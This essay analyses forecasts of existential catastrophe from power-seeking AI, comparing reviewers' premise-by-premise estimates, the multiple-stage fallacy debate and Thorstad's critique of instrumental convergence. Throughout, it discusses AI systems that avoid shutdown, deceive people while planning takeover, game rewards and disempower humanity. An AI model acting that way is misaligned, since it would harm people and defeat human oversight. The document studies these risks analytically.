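The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that ended in May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100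 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Combining the superforecasters' two answers gives a probability of roughly 40% by 2047, about double the estimate that superforecasters gave in 2022 for 2050. The same calculation for the experts gives about 40% by 2050, slightly below the 2022 specialists' estimate. The superforecasters' estimates appear to have risen to about the experts' level, but the questions and the people differ, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

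The panel allows a better comparison because some members answered the same question in mid-2025 and again nine months later. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale for technologies, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New members cannot explain this increase, as they could in Good Judgment's project. However, the predictions were about AI's importance, so the increase doesn't show that members came to see AI as more dangerous.

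Superforecasters still underestimated AI progress after these changes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, judged that most of his own forecasts had also been too slow.

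Panel members now expect serious harm from AI but still consider a global disaster unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The $100 billion threshold is far below the trillion dollars in High-impact failures. The panel most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a power-seeking AI system.

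The experts' median probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to results from the same survey quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The specialists in the 2022 tournament had given 5% and 12% for a very similar question. The two panels had different members, so the lower figures don't show that any expert became less worried. But the median did not rise, even though AI had progressed faster over those four years than almost anyone on either panel had predicted. When the institute asked the 2026 experts to assume that AI would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, their figure for 2100 doubled to 10%.

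## Reviewers who gave higher estimates and objected to the multiplication

The superforecasters put the risk well below Carlsmith's original 5%, but five named reviewers of his report put it higher, from 9% to more than 77%. Three of the five also objected to the method, because they thought that splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying the probabilities tends to give too low an answer. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

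### The five estimates

Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews and chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other. The reviewers are therefore not a representative sample of expert opinion, and an average of their answers would mean little.

Carlsmith published the first batch of reviews on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. It included reviews by Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. Soares also published his review in full, with Carlsmith's replies, as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Eli Lifland, a forecaster, published his review on 30 September 2022, and Carlsmith added it to the collection two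 weeks later. Carlsmith added a review by the philosopher Ben Levinstein on 10 July 2023.

| | Carlsmith | Nanda | Levinstein | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2021 | December 2021 | July 2023 | September 2022 | December 2021 | 2021 |
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 75% | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
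| High-impact failures | 65% | 63% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 64% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 9% | 11% | 30% | 44% | 69% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 9% | 12% | 30% | 65% | Above 77% |

Only Levinstein's review came out after ChatGPT, and his estimate is the second lowest of the five. Each estimate comes from a different person, so his low figure doesn't show that reviewers became less worried after 2021, or that any of them changed their mind.

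All five gave higher figures than Carlsmith for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, the two premises where raising either one could have doubled his total. Differences over Timelines matter less. Lifland gave that premise the same 65% as Carlsmith but reached a total six times as high. Nanda's lower figure for Incentives and higher figure for Disempowerment almost exactly cancel, so Carlsmith would have reached Nanda's total of 9% by raising only Alignment difficulty, to 70%.

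Kokotajlo and Carlsmith also disagreed about dates more than their 2070 estimates suggest. Kokotajlo put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at about 50%, and he read Carlsmith's answers as implying roughly 20%. For 2070, their estimates were closer, at 77% and 65% respectively. Kokotajlo's shorter timeline affected his answers on later premises, because he expected that if the systems came so soon, there would be few or no warning shots and little time for alignment research.

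### Disagreement about warning shots

Carlsmith had counted on smaller disasters to give people a reason to act, but Soares doubted that they would happen. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and that developers might pass through that range of ability very quickly. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. His example was the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. He predicted that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though its benefits were doubtful and its only defenders were a few academics, who had much less money than AI's defenders would have.

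Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control, he expected research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares accepted that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it very unlikely that a failure would grow that large and then stop.

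In the same exchange, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking about revising his estimate for Disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might overlap more with worlds where humanity loses control. This is the closest he came to publishing a reason for raising the probability of a particular premise. The reason was about the link between the two outcomes, not the behavior of any new AI system, and he gave it in 2021, months before he told the student audience that his total had risen.

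Kokotajlo had also anticipated the reasoning behind Carlsmith's increase. Commenting on the 2021 draft, he multiplied Carlsmith's figures for Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment and got about 10%. He objected that this made Carlsmith 90% confident that people would avoid disempowerment even if APS systems were feasible and in demand. Carlsmith answered that the 10% did not seem obviously overconfident to him, though he took some objections of this kind seriously. Two years later he used a very similar calculation, the one that gave 92%, to explain why he had abandoned his original estimate.

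### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky named the objection to multiplication the "multiple-stage fallacy", the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting an event into many steps and doubting each one. His example was statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and put his chance at each at 50%, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Two remaining stages at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

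Yudkowsky thought the main error was to judge the later stages by how the world looks today. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth should go up. Even people who know this rule find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing one. People also forget that an outcome may not require every listed stage, and they avoid extreme probabilities. To match the market, Silver would have needed about 90% and 80% for the two remaining stages, which would have sounded overconfident. Anyone reluctant to give such figures can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

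None of this makes the multiplication itself invalid. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people supply the wrong numbers, and that the method encourages them to.

The Trump forecast is weak evidence for the complaint because it is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after the forecast had gone wrong. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had used as an especially bad example, asked for more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Kaufman added that his probabilities had already been conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier than the rest. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, said that its best forecasters had used the method constantly. Another forecaster, discussing Carlsmith's draft, thought the method usually helped because people tend to overestimate the chance of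 dramatic events. The later reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* calls the fallacy "purported" but still quotes Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

Carlsmith addressed the problem in his report, answering that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and that a direct guess can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Some events do require many conditions, and multiplying small probabilities is the right way to estimate how likely they are. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a person who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards is struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the skill lay in choosing steps that reflect the number of independent doubts, and in making any common cause a separate premise. For instance, if everything depended on whether Trump was a good campaigner, a forecaster should estimate that first.

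Carlsmith suggested that his premises might share some common causes, including very fast AI progress and general incompetence in governments and companies. Either would make several of the later premises more likely together. But he saw no such link between how hard alignment is and how soon APS systems arrive, apart from the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. Someone who came to agree with Yudkowsky would have reason to assign a higher probability to nearly every premise.

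### Survival as the outcome that needs many steps

Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. If people give each step about 50% because they want to seem reasonably uncertain, an argument with *n* steps gives a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version in his appendix. The 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspected that it reflected the number of steps more than anything about AI.

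The appendix also restates the argument in terms of safety. Carlsmith gave 35% to APS systems not being feasible by 2070, 20% to there being no strong incentives to build them if they are feasible, and so on, and again arrived at about 95% for avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this does not help, because in the restated version humanity is safe if any one of six conditions holds. A person who gives each condition 50% will therefore be more than 98% confident of survival. Carlsmith said he had meant the positive wording to address a different bias, people's tendency to think it more responsible to give low probabilities to whatever claim they are considering.

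Soares thought a proper counterweight would be an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. If someone gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the product would be 22.5%, leaving a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these were not his own numbers, but he wanted anyone with a low estimate to explain how it fits with an argument like this.

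The table shows how much depends on the choice of format for a person who answers 50% to every question.

| Form of the argument | Implied chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs six things to happen | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe needs three things to happen | 12.5% |
| Survival needs three things to happen | 87.5% |
| Survival needs six things to happen | 98.4% |

Carlsmith found the survival argument useful but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. People might succeed with less than 20 years, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity still had a 50% chance of surviving whenever at least one condition failed, the chance of survival in Soares's example would rise from 22.5% to about 61%. Soares's version therefore treats helpful conditions as necessary, which is the weakness Yudkowsky warned about.

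The same point has come up in later debates about alignment. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* includes a fictional dialogue in which a pessimist argues that dozens of things will change when AI systems become powerful, and that people cannot handle them all correctly on the first critical attempt. The other character asks whether this is the reasoning the pessimist has ridiculed elsewhere. The question is fair, because someone who distrusts multiplying many probabilities to estimate the chance of catastrophe also has to distrust it for estimating the chance of survival.

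Format explains only part of the difference between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Soares's main estimate comes from the three-premise version, where he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, while Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20% for the same premises. Carlsmith thought they differed because he was somewhat more hopeful about many things at once, including how easy alignment is, how gradually AI will improve, and how well people will respond. Each of these gave him substantial doubt where Soares had almost none, and the doubts combined to lower his estimate.

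### Lifland's question about reaching safety

Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which good players think about the positions from which they would probably win. For AI, such a position would have well-behaved systems in place and almost no chance of anyone building a dangerous one. An intermediate position might also be enough, such as an agreement among the main developers to slow down while safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones.

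Lifland thought Carlsmith's wording led people to ask whether a particular system would take over, when the more important question is whether the world will reach a state in which no developer releases a system that can. If 100 developers each have an independent 1% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, even though each release looks safe on its own. He argued that high figures for the later premises may therefore be justified, but that people hesitate to give them because doing so feels overconfident.

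Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future would bring in too much, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that safety requires a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that the report could have been clearer about this. Lifland accepted that his own approach would make the project harder, but still thought the project needed to ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

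Despite the objection, Lifland's 30% is the product of his six figures. He gave the premises high probabilities, including 90% for High-impact failures and 80% for Disempowerment, so the six-premise format does not always produce a low estimate. He gave about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, whether or not it fits the six premises.

### Why Kokotajlo's 44% became 65%

Kokotajlo's six stage estimates multiply to about 44%, but he explained that his real view was more pessimistic, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. There are two ways to close the 21-point gap between that product and his overall estimate.

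He may have set his probabilities for the individual premises too low. If he kept Timelines at 77%, the other five would have to multiply to 84%, which requires an average of about 97% each. His average is about 89%. Raising five probabilities from 89% to 97% may feel like a minor adjustment, but it increases the total by about half. Yudkowsky described this effect, in which people move each figure slightly towards the middle and the small shifts accumulate.

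The other possibility is that some of Kokotajlo's 65% comes from catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Carlsmith thought Incentives and Alignment difficulty were the premises most likely to be false in such cases. For instance, people might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. If Kokotajlo's figures for the other four premises applied whether or not these two were true, they would multiply to about 65%, his overall estimate. The match may be a coincidence, and Kokotajlo did not describe his estimate that way.

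Carlsmith allows one or two percentage points for such cases, which would close little of a 21-point gap. So Kokotajlo and Carlsmith may disagree about how many catastrophes the premises leave out, as well as about the premises themselves.

Soares ran a similar test on himself. After getting 77% from three premises, he quickly assigned figures to all six and got 69%. The first estimate left 15%, 5% and 5% for its three premises being false. The second left the same amounts plus 10% for alignment not being so hard, which accounts for the whole difference. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to raise his later figures enough, and he considered even 77% somewhat low.

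The effect also appears among people who were much less worried. The reviewer Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was also higher than the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for each stage, though multiplying medians can produce such a gap by itself.

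These differences are as large as revisions people often attribute to evidence. One way to compare them is in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Going from 44% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and going from 5% to 10% multiplies them by about 2.1. Kokotajlo's choice between two ways of stating his view at one moment therefore changed the odds by slightly more than doubling Carlsmith's original estimate would.

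Carlsmith may have raised his own estimate partly to correct for the number of premises, which he too suspected had lowered his total. That correction would raise his estimate even if he had learned nothing new about AI. Without a second set of estimates for the six premises, nobody can separate the correction from a real change in his beliefs about them. A change in the total is good evidence of a change in belief only when the same person has answered the same questions in the same form both times.

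### What the reviewers have published since

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Soares and Nanda have all published work on AI risk since their reviews, but in the later statements below they do not re-estimate the six premises for 2070.

| Reviewer | Estimate in the review | Later statement | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% by 2070 | 70% in July 2026 that AI systems take control in a very large catastrophe | A general estimate, not tied to the six premises |
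| Lifland | 30% by 2070 | 25% by 2100 from his forecasting group in 2022 | A similar outcome, but a later deadline and a group's view |
| Soares | Above 77% by 2070 | A 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone | Conditional on someone building superintelligence |
| Nanda | 9% by 2070 | A 2025 technical paper on AI safety | Not a personal forecast |

Kokotajlo's 70% comes from an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Ryuta Hamamoto, of the company TIMEWELL, pointed out that many people took it as the probability of human extinction, whereas Kokotajlo meant a catastrophe in which AI systems take control. His earlier estimate was 65%, but the questions differ, so the two figures don't show a five-point rise. He also expected APS systems by around 2030 when he gave the earlier figure, so it probably already accounted for much of the progress since then.

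His forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed more visibly. In 2025 he and several colleagues, including Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In an interview with him, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours described it as a route to artificial general intelligence by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that he had moved his timeline later. A delay of a few years barely affects the chance of APS systems by 2070, though by his reasoning it would allow more time for alignment research.

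Lifland's group, Samotsvety, also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI is lower than Lifland's personal 30%, even though it covers 30 more years. He summarised the group's forecasts at about the time he published his review, so the gap reflects a difference between him and his colleagues rather than a fall in his own estimate.

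*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, claims that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. Soares's 2021 figures already implied about a 90% chance of catastrophe if APS systems became feasible by 2070, and most of his hope came from the chance that they would take longer. The book sounds more certain, but it is about systems well above the APS threshold, which he would consider more dangerous even if his views had not changed.

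Nanda went on to work at Google DeepMind, where he was a core contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). The paper sets out technical ways to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Someone could have ample reason to do that work whether they put the risk at 9% or 50%, so his contribution is little evidence of whether his estimate has changed.

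## Reviewers who gave lower estimates, and one who lowered his further

Five named reviewers put the risk below Carlsmith's original 5%, with estimates from 3.5% down to 0.00002%. Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad are philosophers, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI. Carlsmith published their reviews in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They disagreed with him about different premises. Wallace mostly doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, whereas Thorstad thought they probably would but was almost certain that the Alignment difficulty premise was false.

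| | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Wallace | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 55% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 40% | 95% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 75% | 20% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 80% | None given | 50% | 75% | 98% |
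| Overall estimate | 5% | 3.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

### How the same news would move each total

The table below shows which premise lowers each reviewer's total most, found by swapping in Carlsmith's figures one at a time and seeing which swap raises the total most. It also gives each total if Timelines were certain. Wallace's numbers are the product of his five figures.

| Reviewer | Product of own figures | Premise that lowers it most | With Carlsmith's figure for that premise | With Timelines at 100% |
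|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | 3.5% | High-impact failures | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | Timelines | 11% | 17% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Timelines | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty | 0.009% | 0.00003% |

Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all had long timelines, but the arrival of APS systems would affect their totals very differently. Wallace's would rise tenfold to 17%, more than double the 7.9% that Carlsmith's figures give on the same assumption. Wallace thought disaster would very probably follow if people built such systems and found them hard to align. Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's totals would be only about 2%. The gap between Wallace and Aschenbrenner would grow from about one percentage point to 15, even though both would have responded correctly to the same information.

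This calculation keeps Wallace's estimates for the later premises unchanged, which may be wrong. According to Carlsmith's summary of the review, Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI system's goals quite well before they could build an APS system at all, and doubted that they would instil goals through anything as crude as training data. If developers built APS systems by scaling up today's methods, that would be evidence against both ideas, and he would have reason to raise his estimate for Alignment difficulty too. If he raised it to Carlsmith's 40%, his total would be about 23%.

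In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) similarly called his longer timelines an important part of his optimism about alignment. He expected other very capable AI systems to come well before APS systems, so people could use them to work on the problem. Without that interval, his 2% would probably be too low. He also calculated that his total would be about 1.3% (1.35% before rounding) with Carlsmith's figure for Timelines.

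Aschenbrenner's view of AI progress has since changed a great deal. *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript he released in June 2024, argues for the arrival of artificial general intelligence by about 2027 (discussed in Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Three years earlier, he had given APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070. The two forecasts are for different things, and he had said he considered APS systems much less likely than human-level AI in general, but it is hard to see how he could still hold the 25%. He does not appear to have given new figures for the six premises, so it is unclear whether his total rose to 2%, or much further, or whether he became more hopeful about the later stages.

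Dale and Saad report in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that Wallace signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This doesn't show that he had raised his estimate, because a 2% chance of humanity permanently losing control is reason enough to sign. Neither he nor Garfinkel appears to have published a later figure.

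### Reasons for expecting people to stay in control

Aschenbrenner named Disempowerment and Catastrophe as his main disagreements with the report, and together they lower his total almost fourfold. However, Timelines lowers it more than any other single premise.

On Disempowerment, Aschenbrenner argued that powerful agents with bad goals already exist, giving China and Amazon as examples, and that competition and law keep them in check. A misaligned AI system would likewise face other AI systems, rival militaries and governments that could cut off its computing power, if necessary by stopping shipments of chips or firing missiles at data centres. He saw two ways these checks could fail, but thought both unlikely. One system might improve too suddenly for anyone to respond, or many systems might coordinate to deceive people for years. He also thought society was far too cautious about new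 technology, and pointed out that regulators had paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a new variant was spreading.

Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems need not help humans. Humans compete with one another constantly, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. Each could hold off the others, and no human institution could compete with any of them. The systems could all be misaligned at once without conspiring, if nobody had worked out how to align them.

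This is a good reply to the claim that a balance of power is safe in itself. It leaves open whether people, with the tools they can control, would fall that far behind. Carlsmith thought much of the disagreement was about this. Even if people could not align APS systems, they might avoid being overpowered for a time by using computer security, control of chips and weaker AI. Carlsmith thought this would work only temporarily, since the misaligned systems would keep improving. Aschenbrenner was in effect betting that it would work long enough for someone to find a better solution.

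On Catastrophe, Aschenbrenner argued that an AI system with obviously terrible goals would meet fierce resistance, so any that took over would probably be only slightly misaligned. One might, for instance, pursue economic growth and neglect opera. He also thought AI systems might turn out to have better values than people. His 20% for Disempowerment already reflected the first point, because he mostly counted only takeovers with bad results. He halved the remainder to account for the second. If he had counted every takeover under Disempowerment, that figure would have been higher and his figure for Catastrophe lower. Comparing his answers with Carlsmith's premise by premise can therefore mislead, although their totals are comparable.

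Carlsmith rejected both points. He expected that most people in such a world would want their power back and be unable to get it. He also saw no reason why a system trained to maximise clicks would develop anything like human morality.

Garfinkel disagreed most with Carlsmith about Alignment difficulty, which he put at 15% compared with Carlsmith's 40%. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said he found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He was uneasy about describing AI systems as having "objectives" at all, and thought it might be misleading to treat alignment as giving them the right ones.

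He also questioned what form an APS system would take. Thousands of people, using many pieces of software, engineered the International Space Station, and AI systems that take over such work may likewise be a large network of specialised parts. In that case, the design of institutions might be a better guide to the danger than human evolution or psychology, and keeping people involved at key points might work well. Carlsmith agreed that this mattered and that a company such as Google does not behave like one very large person. But he thought developers could face the problems of designing an institution and of understanding its members at once, because the parts would still be neural networks that nobody fully understood.

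Garfinkel did become more worried that people might knowingly use misaligned systems. The report's discussion of why they might do so changed his views more than any other part.

Tarsney's estimates were close to Carlsmith's throughout. He was somewhat more hopeful about preventing very costly failures, and he gave Catastrophe 80% partly because humans might wrongly refuse to share power with AI systems that deserved it. An anonymous software engineer who also reviewed the report gave an overall estimate of 2%, with 90% for Timelines and 80% for Alignment difficulty but only 10% for High-impact failures. This reviewer thought people would learn from small accidents in time to avoid large ones.

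### Shah's revision from 3% to 4%

Rohin Shah, whose objections to earlier arguments Carlsmith had tried to address, estimated the probability of each premise before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and got 3% overall. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) that he thought his probability for High-impact failures had been too low, and that his overall estimate was now more like 4%. He attributed most of the remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5% to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

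Shah named the premise behind the change, which Carlsmith did not do when he raised his own total. Shah did not publish his separate figures, but his totals imply that, if nothing else changed, his figure for High-impact failures rose by about a third, for example from 50% to 67%. In that case, it must have started at roughly 75% or lower, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

He did not explain why he thought the first figure was too low. He may have thought about it longer, or seeing Carlsmith's 65% may have influenced him. The revision appeared in December 2021, and he did not connect it with any new AI system.

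### Thorstad's 0.00002%

Thorstad's six figures multiply to about 1 in 4.5 million, more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's total. Two of them account for most of the difference. His 0.1% for Alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and his 0.5% for Disempowerment is 80 times lower. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for these two premises and kept his other four, his total would have been 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's.

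He put the probability for the timeline stage at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did, so he did not reach his total by doubting that AI would become powerful. According to Carlsmith's summary, he wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he was sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently.

One reader of the reviews wrote that the total had made them guffaw. Another replied that very low credences are not wrong in principle, because anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities has to give most of them tiny probabilities. But this reader also found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous. A more useful comment was that people should hesitate longer over a very low figure in a chain of premises than over a very high one, because giving a premise 100% leaves the total unchanged, while giving it 0.1%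 caps the total at 0.1% whatever the other probabilities are.

Thorstad's two low figures are also hard to reconcile. His numbers imply a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that misaligned APS systems will cause more than $1 trillion of damage. If that happened, he would have learned that he had been badly wrong about how hard these systems are to align. Yet his 0.5% for Disempowerment implies that he would still be 99.5% sure that people would regain control. He could defend this if his confidence rested on governments and armies rather than on anything about AI. Otherwise, he seems to be judging a late stage by the world as it is today, the error Yudkowsky warned about.

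According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later said that even his original total had been too high. He gave no new number, so he may have halved the figure or divided it by a thousand. His later papers explain his reasons with arguments rather than probabilities, and he has said that he thinks stating credences is often harmful.

### Thorstad's argument about instrumental convergence

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that Carlsmith's case needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have supported. He separated three claims that writers often run together:

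- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit can fail because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is larger, because most people want some money and influence, but very few would do serious harm to get more, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

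Carlsmith tried to fill this gap by arguing that AI systems may well have the wrong goals. Thorstad accepted that some misalignment is likely, but thought the argument requires extreme misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A system would pose the danger Carlsmith describes only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so highly that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

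The usual evidence for misalignment comes from small experiments. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thought such errors would become rarer as systems better understood what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, giving moral reasons.

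That answer is weak evidence. It shows that the model could recognise the right response to a leading question, but a system can know what people want without being motivated to do it. Thorstad himself noted that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plan. What models do when their instructions conflict with their apparent goals would be better evidence than what they say they would do.

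Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), described a "wise fool" problem, which is that many arguments assume AI systems will be clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. He allowed that a superintelligent system might understand those reasons and not care about them, but said that anyone who claims this has to argue for it rather than assume it.

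Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrated on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who compared the options that different actions leave open. In a simplified case, an agent that cares about the long run can either shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders, and in four of them the highest value falls on a state in the room. With nine states in the room, the share rises to nine in ten. The agent therefore does better by avoiding shutdown on most assignments of value. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

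Thorstad raised three objections: the theorem is about keeping options open, it defines power as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and an agent could seek power in this sense in order to save whales.

He then imagined replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most assignments of value now favour going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

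The last and deepest objection is that counting the possible assignments of value does not show which ones training is likely to produce. For example, Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more assignments that favour crime. But these possibilities don't make it more likely that he would have grown up to be a criminal.

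### Replies to Thorstad

These objections seem right about the theorem, but Carlsmith's estimate doesn't depend on it. He gave Alignment difficulty 40% because the way developers train systems gives them little direct control over a system's goals. Thorstad criticizes this reasoning mainly by pointing to the moral understanding of language models, for which he has less evidence.

Carlsmith has conceded part of the point. He has called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report, and accepted that it does not by itself show that AI systems will seek power in the situations they actually face, which depends on their goals, abilities and circumstances together. He observed that most people never try to build a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion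 dollars. He now thinks there is no very clean argument about AI systems that would find it hard to take over, only a list of difficulties that grow more worrying as a takeover becomes easier. He thinks something close to the classic argument still applies to systems that could take over easily and in many different ways.

Thorstad could answer that a decent person would not take the cheque if it belonged to someone else. The dispute then depends on whether training will give AI systems scruples strong enough to hold when a takeover would be easy, which neither a theorem nor an analogy with people can settle.

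Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a stronger claim than Carlsmith's premises require. Under it, a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree, but High-impact failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. Disempowerment concerns the combined effect of all this power-seeking. As in the chimpanzee example, many systems could each take a limited amount of power and together leave humans with almost none, without any of them aiming to rule the world. Much of the risk would therefore remain even if most intelligent agents would not pursue world domination.

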